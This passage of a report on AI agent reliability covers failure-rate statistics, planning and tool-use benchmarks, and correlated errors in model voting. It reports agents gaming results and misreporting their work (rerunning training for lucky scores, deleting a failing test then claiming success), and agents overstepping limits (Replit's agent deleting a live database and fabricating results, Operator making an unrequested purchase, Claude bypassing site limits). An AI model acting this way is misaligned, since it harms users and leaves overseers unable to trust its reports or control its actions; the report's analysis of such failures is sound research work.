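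Weighting the scores equally is also a choice that affects the ranking. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 on GAIA 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, an average of 0.79. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 0.72, 0.71 and 0.91, an average of 0.78. GPT-5.5 is just ahead, but someone who cared mainly about repeatable behaviour would put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Robustness scores are high for nearly every model, so they raise all the averages and make the models look more alike. Rabanser and colleagues say that users should choose their own weights and look at the separate metrics. They add that consistency may not be desirable at all in a brainstorming tool.

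The tests probably also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to zero where a model allowed it. Developers often need a higher setting to get the best accuracy, and their agents would then vary more.

### What it takes to prove high reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a closed trial to real work. A customer-service agent might need a certain level of consistency and predictability, and a coding agent might face stricter limits on destructive actions such as deleting files.

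The paper gives no numbers for these thresholds, but it cites some from older industries. American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the strictest level of an international standard for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Engineers can set such figures because they have agreed on what counts as a failure and on the conditions under which the system will operate.

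The paper also argues that its metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. This is plausible, but the researchers matched each incident to a metric only after it had happened. A test can only catch what its tasks include, and neither GAIA nor τ-bench has tasks in which an agent looks after a live database.

Showing that an agent meets an agreed reliability threshold takes a lot of testing. If an agent fails on a fraction f of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough failure-free runs that an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all. So n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995.

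| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 in total. For other low failure rates, the number of runs needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the rate.

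The third row applies to the team of five described earlier, in which every agent had to succeed 99.8% of the time for the team to succeed 99%. A developer would need about 1,500 failure-free runs of each agent to show that it was this reliable. Testing the whole team would take only 299 runs and would also catch failures at the handoffs. But the result would hold only for that arrangement of agents, so the developer would have to test again after changing it.

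Current benchmarks have far too few tasks for this. If an agent passed all 26 verified τ-bench tasks, and those tasks were a random sample of the work it would face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the 3,000 runs must be independent samples of that work. An agent that has made thousands of successful bookings to Seattle may still handle cancellations badly. Repetition does help measure how dependable an agent is on one particular task, but five runs are too few. An agent that succeeds in all five gets a perfect consistency score for that task, but it could still fail up to 45% of the time.

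Reliability is easier to prove in designs with small steps that take little work to run and check. The MAKER researchers could sample 10,000 moves of their puzzle before the main run because each move needed only a short reply, which a program could check against the right answer. Testing an agent that takes on a week of engineering work would require 3,000 different jobs of that size, someone to judge the results, and another 3,000 jobs if the developer replaced the model.

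## How single agents fail at planning and reasoning

Designers who want a second agent to catch the first agent's mistakes need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect, as well as how often they occur. An agent can make a plan that breaks a rule, carry out a sound plan badly, believe something false about the situation, or stop before the work is finished. The second agent often sees only the final output, where some of these mistakes leave almost no trace.

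### Four faults and what a reviewer can see

Suppose a traveller wants to spend one night in a city. The agent picks a cheap apartment within the budget, but the listing requires at least two nights. A second agent can spot this before anyone books, as long as it can see the listing, because the itinerary gives only the apartment's name and price. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes an increasingly common arrangement that makes this check easier. A planner writes out the plan with its constraints and success criteria, and an executor with narrower permissions carries it out.

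An agent can also fail when carrying out a sound plan. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, asked agents to invent a method for training language models that would match a recently published one. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5.1 probably knew the published method from its training data. It tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. The method had worked for the people who published it, so the idea was good. But a reviewer who saw only the bad results would have to read the code or run it again to tell whether the idea or the implementation was poor.

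*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra mistook this for evidence about the models' abilities and presented it as a key finding.

This mistake is easy to miss. If a model would have answered 60% of the questions correctly with enough room, losing 22% of its runs at random would cut its score to about 47%, which looks like an ordinary result. A second agent that read only the summary would probably accept that score. The blank answers are a clue if the summary mentions them, but the second agent would need the settings and the raw replies to be sure of the cause.

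Last, an agent can wrongly judge that its task is finished. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic. It handed in a graph too crowded to communicate effectively, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. Only a reviewer with better taste than the agent could see this fault in the output. If a task comes with tests, such as writing a program that must give certain results, the reviewer could run them instead.

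An agent may also submit work after recognising that it hasn't succeeded. In the training-method test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. In their transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. After Owen and Bye discounted such gains and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none.

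### How a program checks a plan

For some planning problems, we can check much more firmly whether a plan works. The classic example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block A sits on block B, block C is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The plan "pick up B, put B on C" fails at the first step, because the hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In a correct plan, the hand moves A to the table, then picks up B and puts it on C.

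A program can check this without any understanding of blocks. It stores the current state as a set of facts, s, such as "A is on B" and "the hand is empty". Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). The action is legal if every fact in pre(a) is also in s. The program then calculates the next state:

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

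Each action removes the facts it makes false from the state and adds the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is legal when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

This check exposes all four faults, although it doesn't always show which one occurred. An agent that wrongly believes B is clear will try to pick it up, and the program will reject the move just as it would if the agent had ignored the rule. An agent that stops too early leaves a goal unmet. But the program checks the plan only against the written description. If that description didn't mention that B is too heavy for the robot, the program would approve a plan the robot couldn't carry out.

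*TravelPlanner*, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents on planning trips that last several days, and it also uses a program to check the plans. The program looks up the flights, hotels and restaurants in a database and checks them against the traveller's budget and requests. It also applies common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. A plan with even one violation fails.

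### How planning scores have changed

Early scores on planning tests were poor. *PlanBench*, from Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues in 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and GPT-4 later solved about a third of them. When the researchers kept the logic identical but replaced the names with unrelated words, so that picking up a block became "attack", GPT-4 solved fewer than one problem in 20.

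In September 2024 the same research group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but only 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

Newer models plan better. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared three language models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on much harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a little over half, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer. Disguising the names in the problems still hurt all three models' performance, though less than it had hurt that of earlier models.

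Although GPT-5 matches LAMA's score, other agents can't depend on it as much. LAMA builds its plans from legal actions, so when it fails it returns no plan. When a language model fails, it may return a plan that doesn't work, and another agent may act on that plan unless something checks it first.

Travel planning has improved too, but results depend on the task. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the original TravelPlanner requests when it had to look up the information itself. In January 2025, Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google reported in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* that Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve more than 98% of the problems in TravelPlanner and in Natural Plan, a set of trip-planning and scheduling problems. The same model had solved 35% of Natural Plan's trip-planning problems with ordinary prompting.

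The model received the relevant travel information in advance, and a program pointed out the faults in its drafts so that it could revise them. The full task, which includes finding that information, remained much harder. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used several agents to search for information, work out the constraints and check the plans, and passed 44% of the TravelPlanner requests, compared with 23% for the best alternative. The two studies used different models and methods, so the gap between 98% and 44% doesn't measure the effect of searching alone. It does show that a high score for planning from complete information is weak evidence of how well an agent will plan when it must first find the facts.

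Models have continued to improve at games that a program can score. In Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and early choices affect what is possible later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

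In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that language models could not really reason. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time: Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and a river crossing. A simulator checked every move.

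On the smallest puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the complete algorithm for Towers of Hanoi made little difference, because they still failed to carry it out.

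Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Claude Opus as first author. It argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose because the list of moves was too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models could write one. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

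The output limit can explain the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but not on the smaller ones. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek. But the models were already failing with ten disks, where the final list needs only about 10,000 tokens. Writing a short program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence of planning, because the solution appears in many textbooks.

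However, success can collapse suddenly even when a model's error rate per move is constant and fairly small, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of completing the puzzle with five disks, an 8% chance with eight and almost no chance with ten.

Lawsen's objection to the river crossing puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their protector must cross a river, and no one may be left with another pair's protector unless their own is there. Apple used a three-seat boat for the larger versions, which can't be solved with six or more pairs, so the researchers had counted models as failing at impossible puzzles.

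This explains only part of the result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. It typically made an illegal move after about four moves, but on Towers of Hanoi with ten disks it often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. The number of moves a puzzle requires is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reported mixed results in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still struggled with Towers of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to work a few moves at a time instead of giving one enormous answer. They easily handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests. A crossing that large is possible only if the boat holds at least four people, and then any number of pairs can cross by repeating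 a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back.

Later work undermined the idea of a fixed limit. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of simple addition in one turn, about as many as an 11-disk Hanoi puzzle requires. MAKER's small agents solved the 20-disk puzzle by voting on each move. But Pushkin and Abbé traced o4-mini's errors on Checkers Jumping to a few hard moves, which supports Apple's observation that some short puzzles are harder than long ones.

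### Work that no program can grade

Most office work has no simulator. A client can tell a good design from a bad one, but can't write down every rule it must satisfy. The Remote Labor Index therefore gives agents real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and asks people to compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later scores were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

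Epoch AI tested agents on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

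*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The models' main weakness in the research tasks was poor judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. A first attempt may contain no false statements and break no explicit rules, so a reviewer looking for errors could approve it unless they recognised that a better version was possible.

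Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A team in which one copy of a model writes and another reviews may therefore confidently accept unfinished work. The reviewer could still catch a broken link or a wrong total, but its approval would be weak evidence that the work was good enough.

Epoch's tests are small, and they reflect what one organisation expects. They can also hide progress, because Epoch removes tasks the models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that work. An agent that fails every remaining task may still be dependable on the ones Epoch removed.

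In its November 2026 assessment, METR found a similar weakness in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The rating points to improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' verdict without knowing where METR set the bar.

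In another of METR's tasks, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is closer to a reviewer's job than a planner's, so this result suggests that adding a second agent won't reliably make up for the first one's poor judgment, at least when the work depends on the quality of an argument and no program can check it.

However, agents are not always better at work that can be checked than at work that requires judgment. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 79% of the tasks staff gave them in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models to users. Code is usually easier to test than a decision about whether a training run is going well. Testing code helps a team reject bad attempts, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will produce a good one.

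## How single agents fail at using tools

Even a sound plan can fail if one tool call goes wrong. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had agents mark a class's homework. The agent finds the submissions in its email, runs each student's Python program, and enters 10 in an online gradebook if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

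An agent can fail at several points even when a task takes a single tool call, such as entering one score in a gradebook. It has to recognise that it needs a tool, choose the right one, and fill in the student's ID, the assignment and the score. After the harness runs the call, the agent has to read the reply correctly and check that the gradebook shows the right score for the right student.

### Starting the call

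Agents sometimes fail to call a tool they need. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The best model, Grok 4.3, skipped the tool on 12% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16%. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for all but one of the models.

An agent can also call a tool when it doesn't need one. Most models almost never did this on Soni's 250 control questions, but Llama 3.1 70B did it on 78% of them. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did, so the difference probably comes from training. A needless search wastes only a little time, so the mistake matters more with tools that spend money, such as one that places orders.

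In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) studied where tool calls failed in a team of three agents that checked invoices against a database. One agent read the invoice, another searched and updated the database, and the third coordinated the work. Each model attempted the same 1,980 cases. These are the results for eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Failed cases | Call missing or malformed | Wrong details in the call | Error or bad result from the tool |
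|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,704 | 1,644 | 60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 845 | 821 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67 | 65 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 284 | 189 | 94 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 0 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the small Qwen models' failures happened before any tool ran. The researchers read 200 such failures by three small models. In about 68% of them, the agent replied in words, for example stating the amount of a payment instead of searching the database for it. In the rest, it attempted a call that the software couldn't run, such as one with the wrong tool name.

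These failures disappeared in Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 but returned in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues conclude that starting the call is the main bottleneck for models of every size. Their counts don't support this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which always started the call. When it failed, it had usually got the details wrong.

The two perfect scores are good evidence that failures are rare on invoices like these, which the researchers made up for the test. Even if the cases were a random sample of a company's real work, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.15%. Soni's much higher rates for strong models may reflect a different kind of question. A model can't have memorised a company's payments, but it may be able to give a plausible answer to a medical or legal question from its training, which would make it less likely to look the answer up.

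### Choosing the tool and filling in the details

Agents often have to choose from a long list of tools. The Tool Decathlon includes 604 tools from 32 applications, and the agent has between 28 and 128 of them available for each task.

*Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on collections of tools that change over time, as real software does. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 90% of the tools relevant to its tasks, but only about 20% of the tools it picked were relevant. Models did better with shorter lists of tools, and improved markedly when the researchers also removed tools that were no longer available or that overlapped with more efficient ones.

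The agent then has to fill in the tool's arguments, the details the tool needs to run. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) identifies five kinds of mistake, including leaving out a required argument and inventing one that the tool doesn't recognise. Both can stop the call from running, which alerts the agent to the problem. A believable but wrong value is more dangerous because the tool accepts it.

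Agents are prone to this when they lack information. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes a study in which users left out a detail that a tool required. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. If the homework agent made up a missing student ID, it could give the score to the wrong student.

### When the tool itself fails

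*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested how agents cope with faults deliberately introduced into their tools. The agents did simple jobs, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight, while 15% to 20% of their tool calls went wrong. Some calls timed out, and others hit a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time). Others returned data that was incomplete, out of date or in a new format.

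The agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when timeouts were the only fault and in 75 of 80 with only rate limits, a difference that could easily be chance. Gupta found that agents facing rate limits sometimes abandoned the task instead of trying again. Faults did more damage when the instructions were also reworded, with Gemini 2.0 Flash's score falling from 97% to 84%.

Gupta also compared two ways of running the agents. The simpler one, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, and it recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. This difference could also be due to chance, but it gives developers no reason to expect that adding reflection will help an agent recover from an outage.

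Gupta tested only two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. In Princeton's more recent tests, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to faults, but few of those faults probably reached it. Developers can use *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) to test newer agents more precisely. It replays the same faults on every run, including misleading error messages, so developers can tell whether a change to an agent's retry rules has helped.

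### Reading the reply

For each question that required a tool, Soni made the tool return a value that contradicted the one a model had probably memorised. The agent was supposed to use the tool's value. Grok 4.3 called the tool but ignored the result on fewer than 2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on 30%. Agents rarely added invented data to a result, and the highest rate for any model was 2.4%.

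The stronger models therefore nearly always accept what a tool returns. Soni's test rewards this, and accepting the tool's value is usually right, since a database is more likely to be up to date than a model's memory. But an agent with a perfect score on this test would also accept a wrong value from a broken tool.

Very long replies from tools can also make agents fail. In the Tool Decathlon, about 15% to 35% of each model's runs included an overlong reply, such as the full source code of a web page. Most models succeeded less often on those runs, even though the tasks were often logically simple.

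Li and colleagues found no significant link between how often a model's tool calls produced errors and how many tasks it completed. They suggest that error messages help agents learn how a tool works, so the agents can correct their next call. This is one reason to be wary of measuring an agent by its share of error-free calls.

### When every call works and the task still fails

Suppose the homework agent runs a student's first submission, which crashes, and overlooks a corrected version that the student sent the next day. It enters a 0, and the tool returns a confirmation. Every call has worked, but the student has the wrong grade. To find the mistake, the agent would have to compare the gradebook with the instructions and the inbox, because the confirmation shows only that the call ran as written.

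For this reason Li and colleagues judge success by the final state of the software, as τ-bench does. In late 2025 the best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed an average of 38.6% of the tasks per attempt. Of the 108 tasks, it completed 22 on all three attempts, 34 on only one or two, and 52 on none.

The pⁿ formula doesn't fit the results well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 20 rounds of tool calls per task, so by the formula, a 38.6% success rate would mean that about 95% of rounds went right. But when Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by length, the longest third was no harder than the middle third. They suspect that agents often failed because they stopped before looking at all the available information. An agent that did this could fail even if every call it made was right.

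Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists computer use and long office tasks among the model's largest improvements over Claude Opus 4.8. The card also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Agents also report success when part of the work is missing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of this in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It removed a test that kept failing, mentioned the removal in its reasoning, and then said it had converted the tests. Running the remaining tests would not have revealed that one was missing.

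A 2% rate of misreporting matters more in a team. If five agents each did part of a job and misreported their results independently at that rate, about one job in ten would include at least one false report.

### Actions that are hard to undo

A tool call can do harm immediately, while a wrong answer does none until someone acts on it. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him. Operator completed the purchase correctly, but Fowler had asked it only to search.

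In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when, by his account, it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did so during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

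The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. As Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog, Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

Retries are also risky, because the first attempt may have worked. Suppose a payment tool loses its reply on 2% of calls, and in half of those cases the payment has already gone through. An agent that always retries will pay twice about once in every 100 payments. It could avoid this by checking whether the first payment went through before trying again.

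ReliabilityBench doesn't appear to test whether agents repeat an action that had already gone through when the call timed out. In Gupta's outline of the code, a call that times out returns an error message without running the tool, so the agent can always retry safely. An agent could recover from every timeout in that test and still make duplicate bookings in real use.

Persistence can also lead an agent to bypass restrictions it should respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done, including submitting a sensitive form and working around limits on data access. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal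 Tests* (2026).

More skill with tools would not necessarily prevent such actions. An agent that is good at getting past a faulty tool may also be good at getting past a limit that someone set on purpose. Tests of recovery should therefore include some obstacles where the right response is to stop.

Newer models seem less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed a simulated test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, which used contexts taken from coding work, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview then acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the testers wrote the openings, these figures don't show how often the models act this way in ordinary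 use.

According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses during use inside Anthropic included an attempt to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01%, a job of 1,000 independent responses would have about a 10% chance of at least one such attempt.

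### How a bad result becomes another agent's fact

Suppose a second agent emails every student with a 0 in the gradebook, and a third uses the same scores to write a report on the class. The student whose corrected program the first agent overlooked has a 0, but the gradebook doesn't record which version the agent ran, so the other two agents have no reason to doubt the score. The gradebook, the email and the report then all agree, and someone who compares them may take this as confirmation, although all three depend on the same mistaken tool call.

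When an agent receives another agent's mistake, it arrives as the result of the receiving agent's own tool call, and strong models rarely reject such results. When Grok 4.3 called the tool in Soni's test, it used the returned value about 98% of the time, even though the value contradicted what it had probably memorised. Relying on tool results makes an agent good at using tools, but it also makes the agent likely to pass on another agent's error.

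An agent can skip a tool call and make up the result, as a small model in the invoice team did when it replied that a payment was $1,234.56 without searching the database. A coordinator that saw only this reply couldn't distinguish it from a report of a real search. The harness's log would show that no search had taken place, so a program could catch the mistake by checking the log before passing the message on.

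That check wouldn't catch the homework error, because the log would contain a real submission, a real test and a successful update to the gradebook. Another agent would have to search the inbox again for a later submission to discover that the score was wrong, repeating part of the first agent's work.

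## Whether agents make the same mistakes

A second agent that searches the inbox again will miss the homework mistake if it overlooks the same email. Suppose two agents each get 5% of the scores wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of the scores, and comparing their results exposes nearly all the mistakes. If they always get the same scores wrong in the same way, the comparison exposes none. Majority voting also fails when most of the agents make the same error.

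### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people each write a program independently to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters of the method assumed that the programs' failures would also be independent.

To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more.

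Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

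Voting would still have helped. By the paper's counts, an average program alone fails on about 700 tests in a million. If we picked three of the programs at random, two or more would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, so voting makes the system about 19 times more reliable. If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail together on only about one test in a million, and voting would make the system more than 600 times more reliable.

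Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said it tested one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. The method was expensive because three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

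### How many votes a team really has

Researchers often summarise shared errors with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two voters' errors are independent and 1 when the voters are always right or wrong together. If each is wrong on a share p of the questions, both are wrong on a share p² + r·p(1 − p). Two voters who are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 1% of the time if r is 0, and 5% if r is 0.44.

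For N voters with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number of voters is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The share of voters who are wrong varies from question to question. With N independent voters, the variance of this share is 1/N of a single voter's variance. A correlation of r between voters' errors multiplies the variance of the share by 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number of voters is the size of an independent group whose share of wrong voters would have the same variance.

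| Correlation (r) | 3 voters count as | 9 voters count as | 1,000 voters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of voters can't exceed 1/r, however many join. *Odds Law* (2026) also covers voters that share a cause of error but are otherwise independent. It proves that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

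*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a result close to the third row of the table for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On another task, choosing the better of two replies, the average correlation was 0.440, and they were equivalent to 1.99.

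The panel judged 72.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, and its best member judged 71.8% correctly. On the second task, the best member beat the panel, 95.5% to 92.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

Even when all nine models agreed about a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these pairs were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

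### Agreement on the same wrong answer

For a vote, it also matters whether models that are wrong give the same wrong answer, because scattered wrong votes are easier to outvote.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake by looking only at questions both got wrong. Overall agreement would reveal little about their errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

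Models agreed more when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Their regression for the first leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

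The researchers suggest that models may be converging, and cite other work that found similar internal representations in different models, but they didn't test the cause. Part of the pattern could have less worrying explanations. The questions that accurate models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share an error when they had all answered correctly.

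Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in October 2026 (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The researchers blame shared errors for the vote's poor result, but weak models probably contributed too, because every vote counted equally and the least accurate model scored only 0.577. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust.

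Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but can't agree on it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### What correlation can't reveal

The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how well a group will do. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and a different model misses each of the others. In the second, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both cases any two models share exactly one error, as independence would predict, so r is 0. But a majority vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second.

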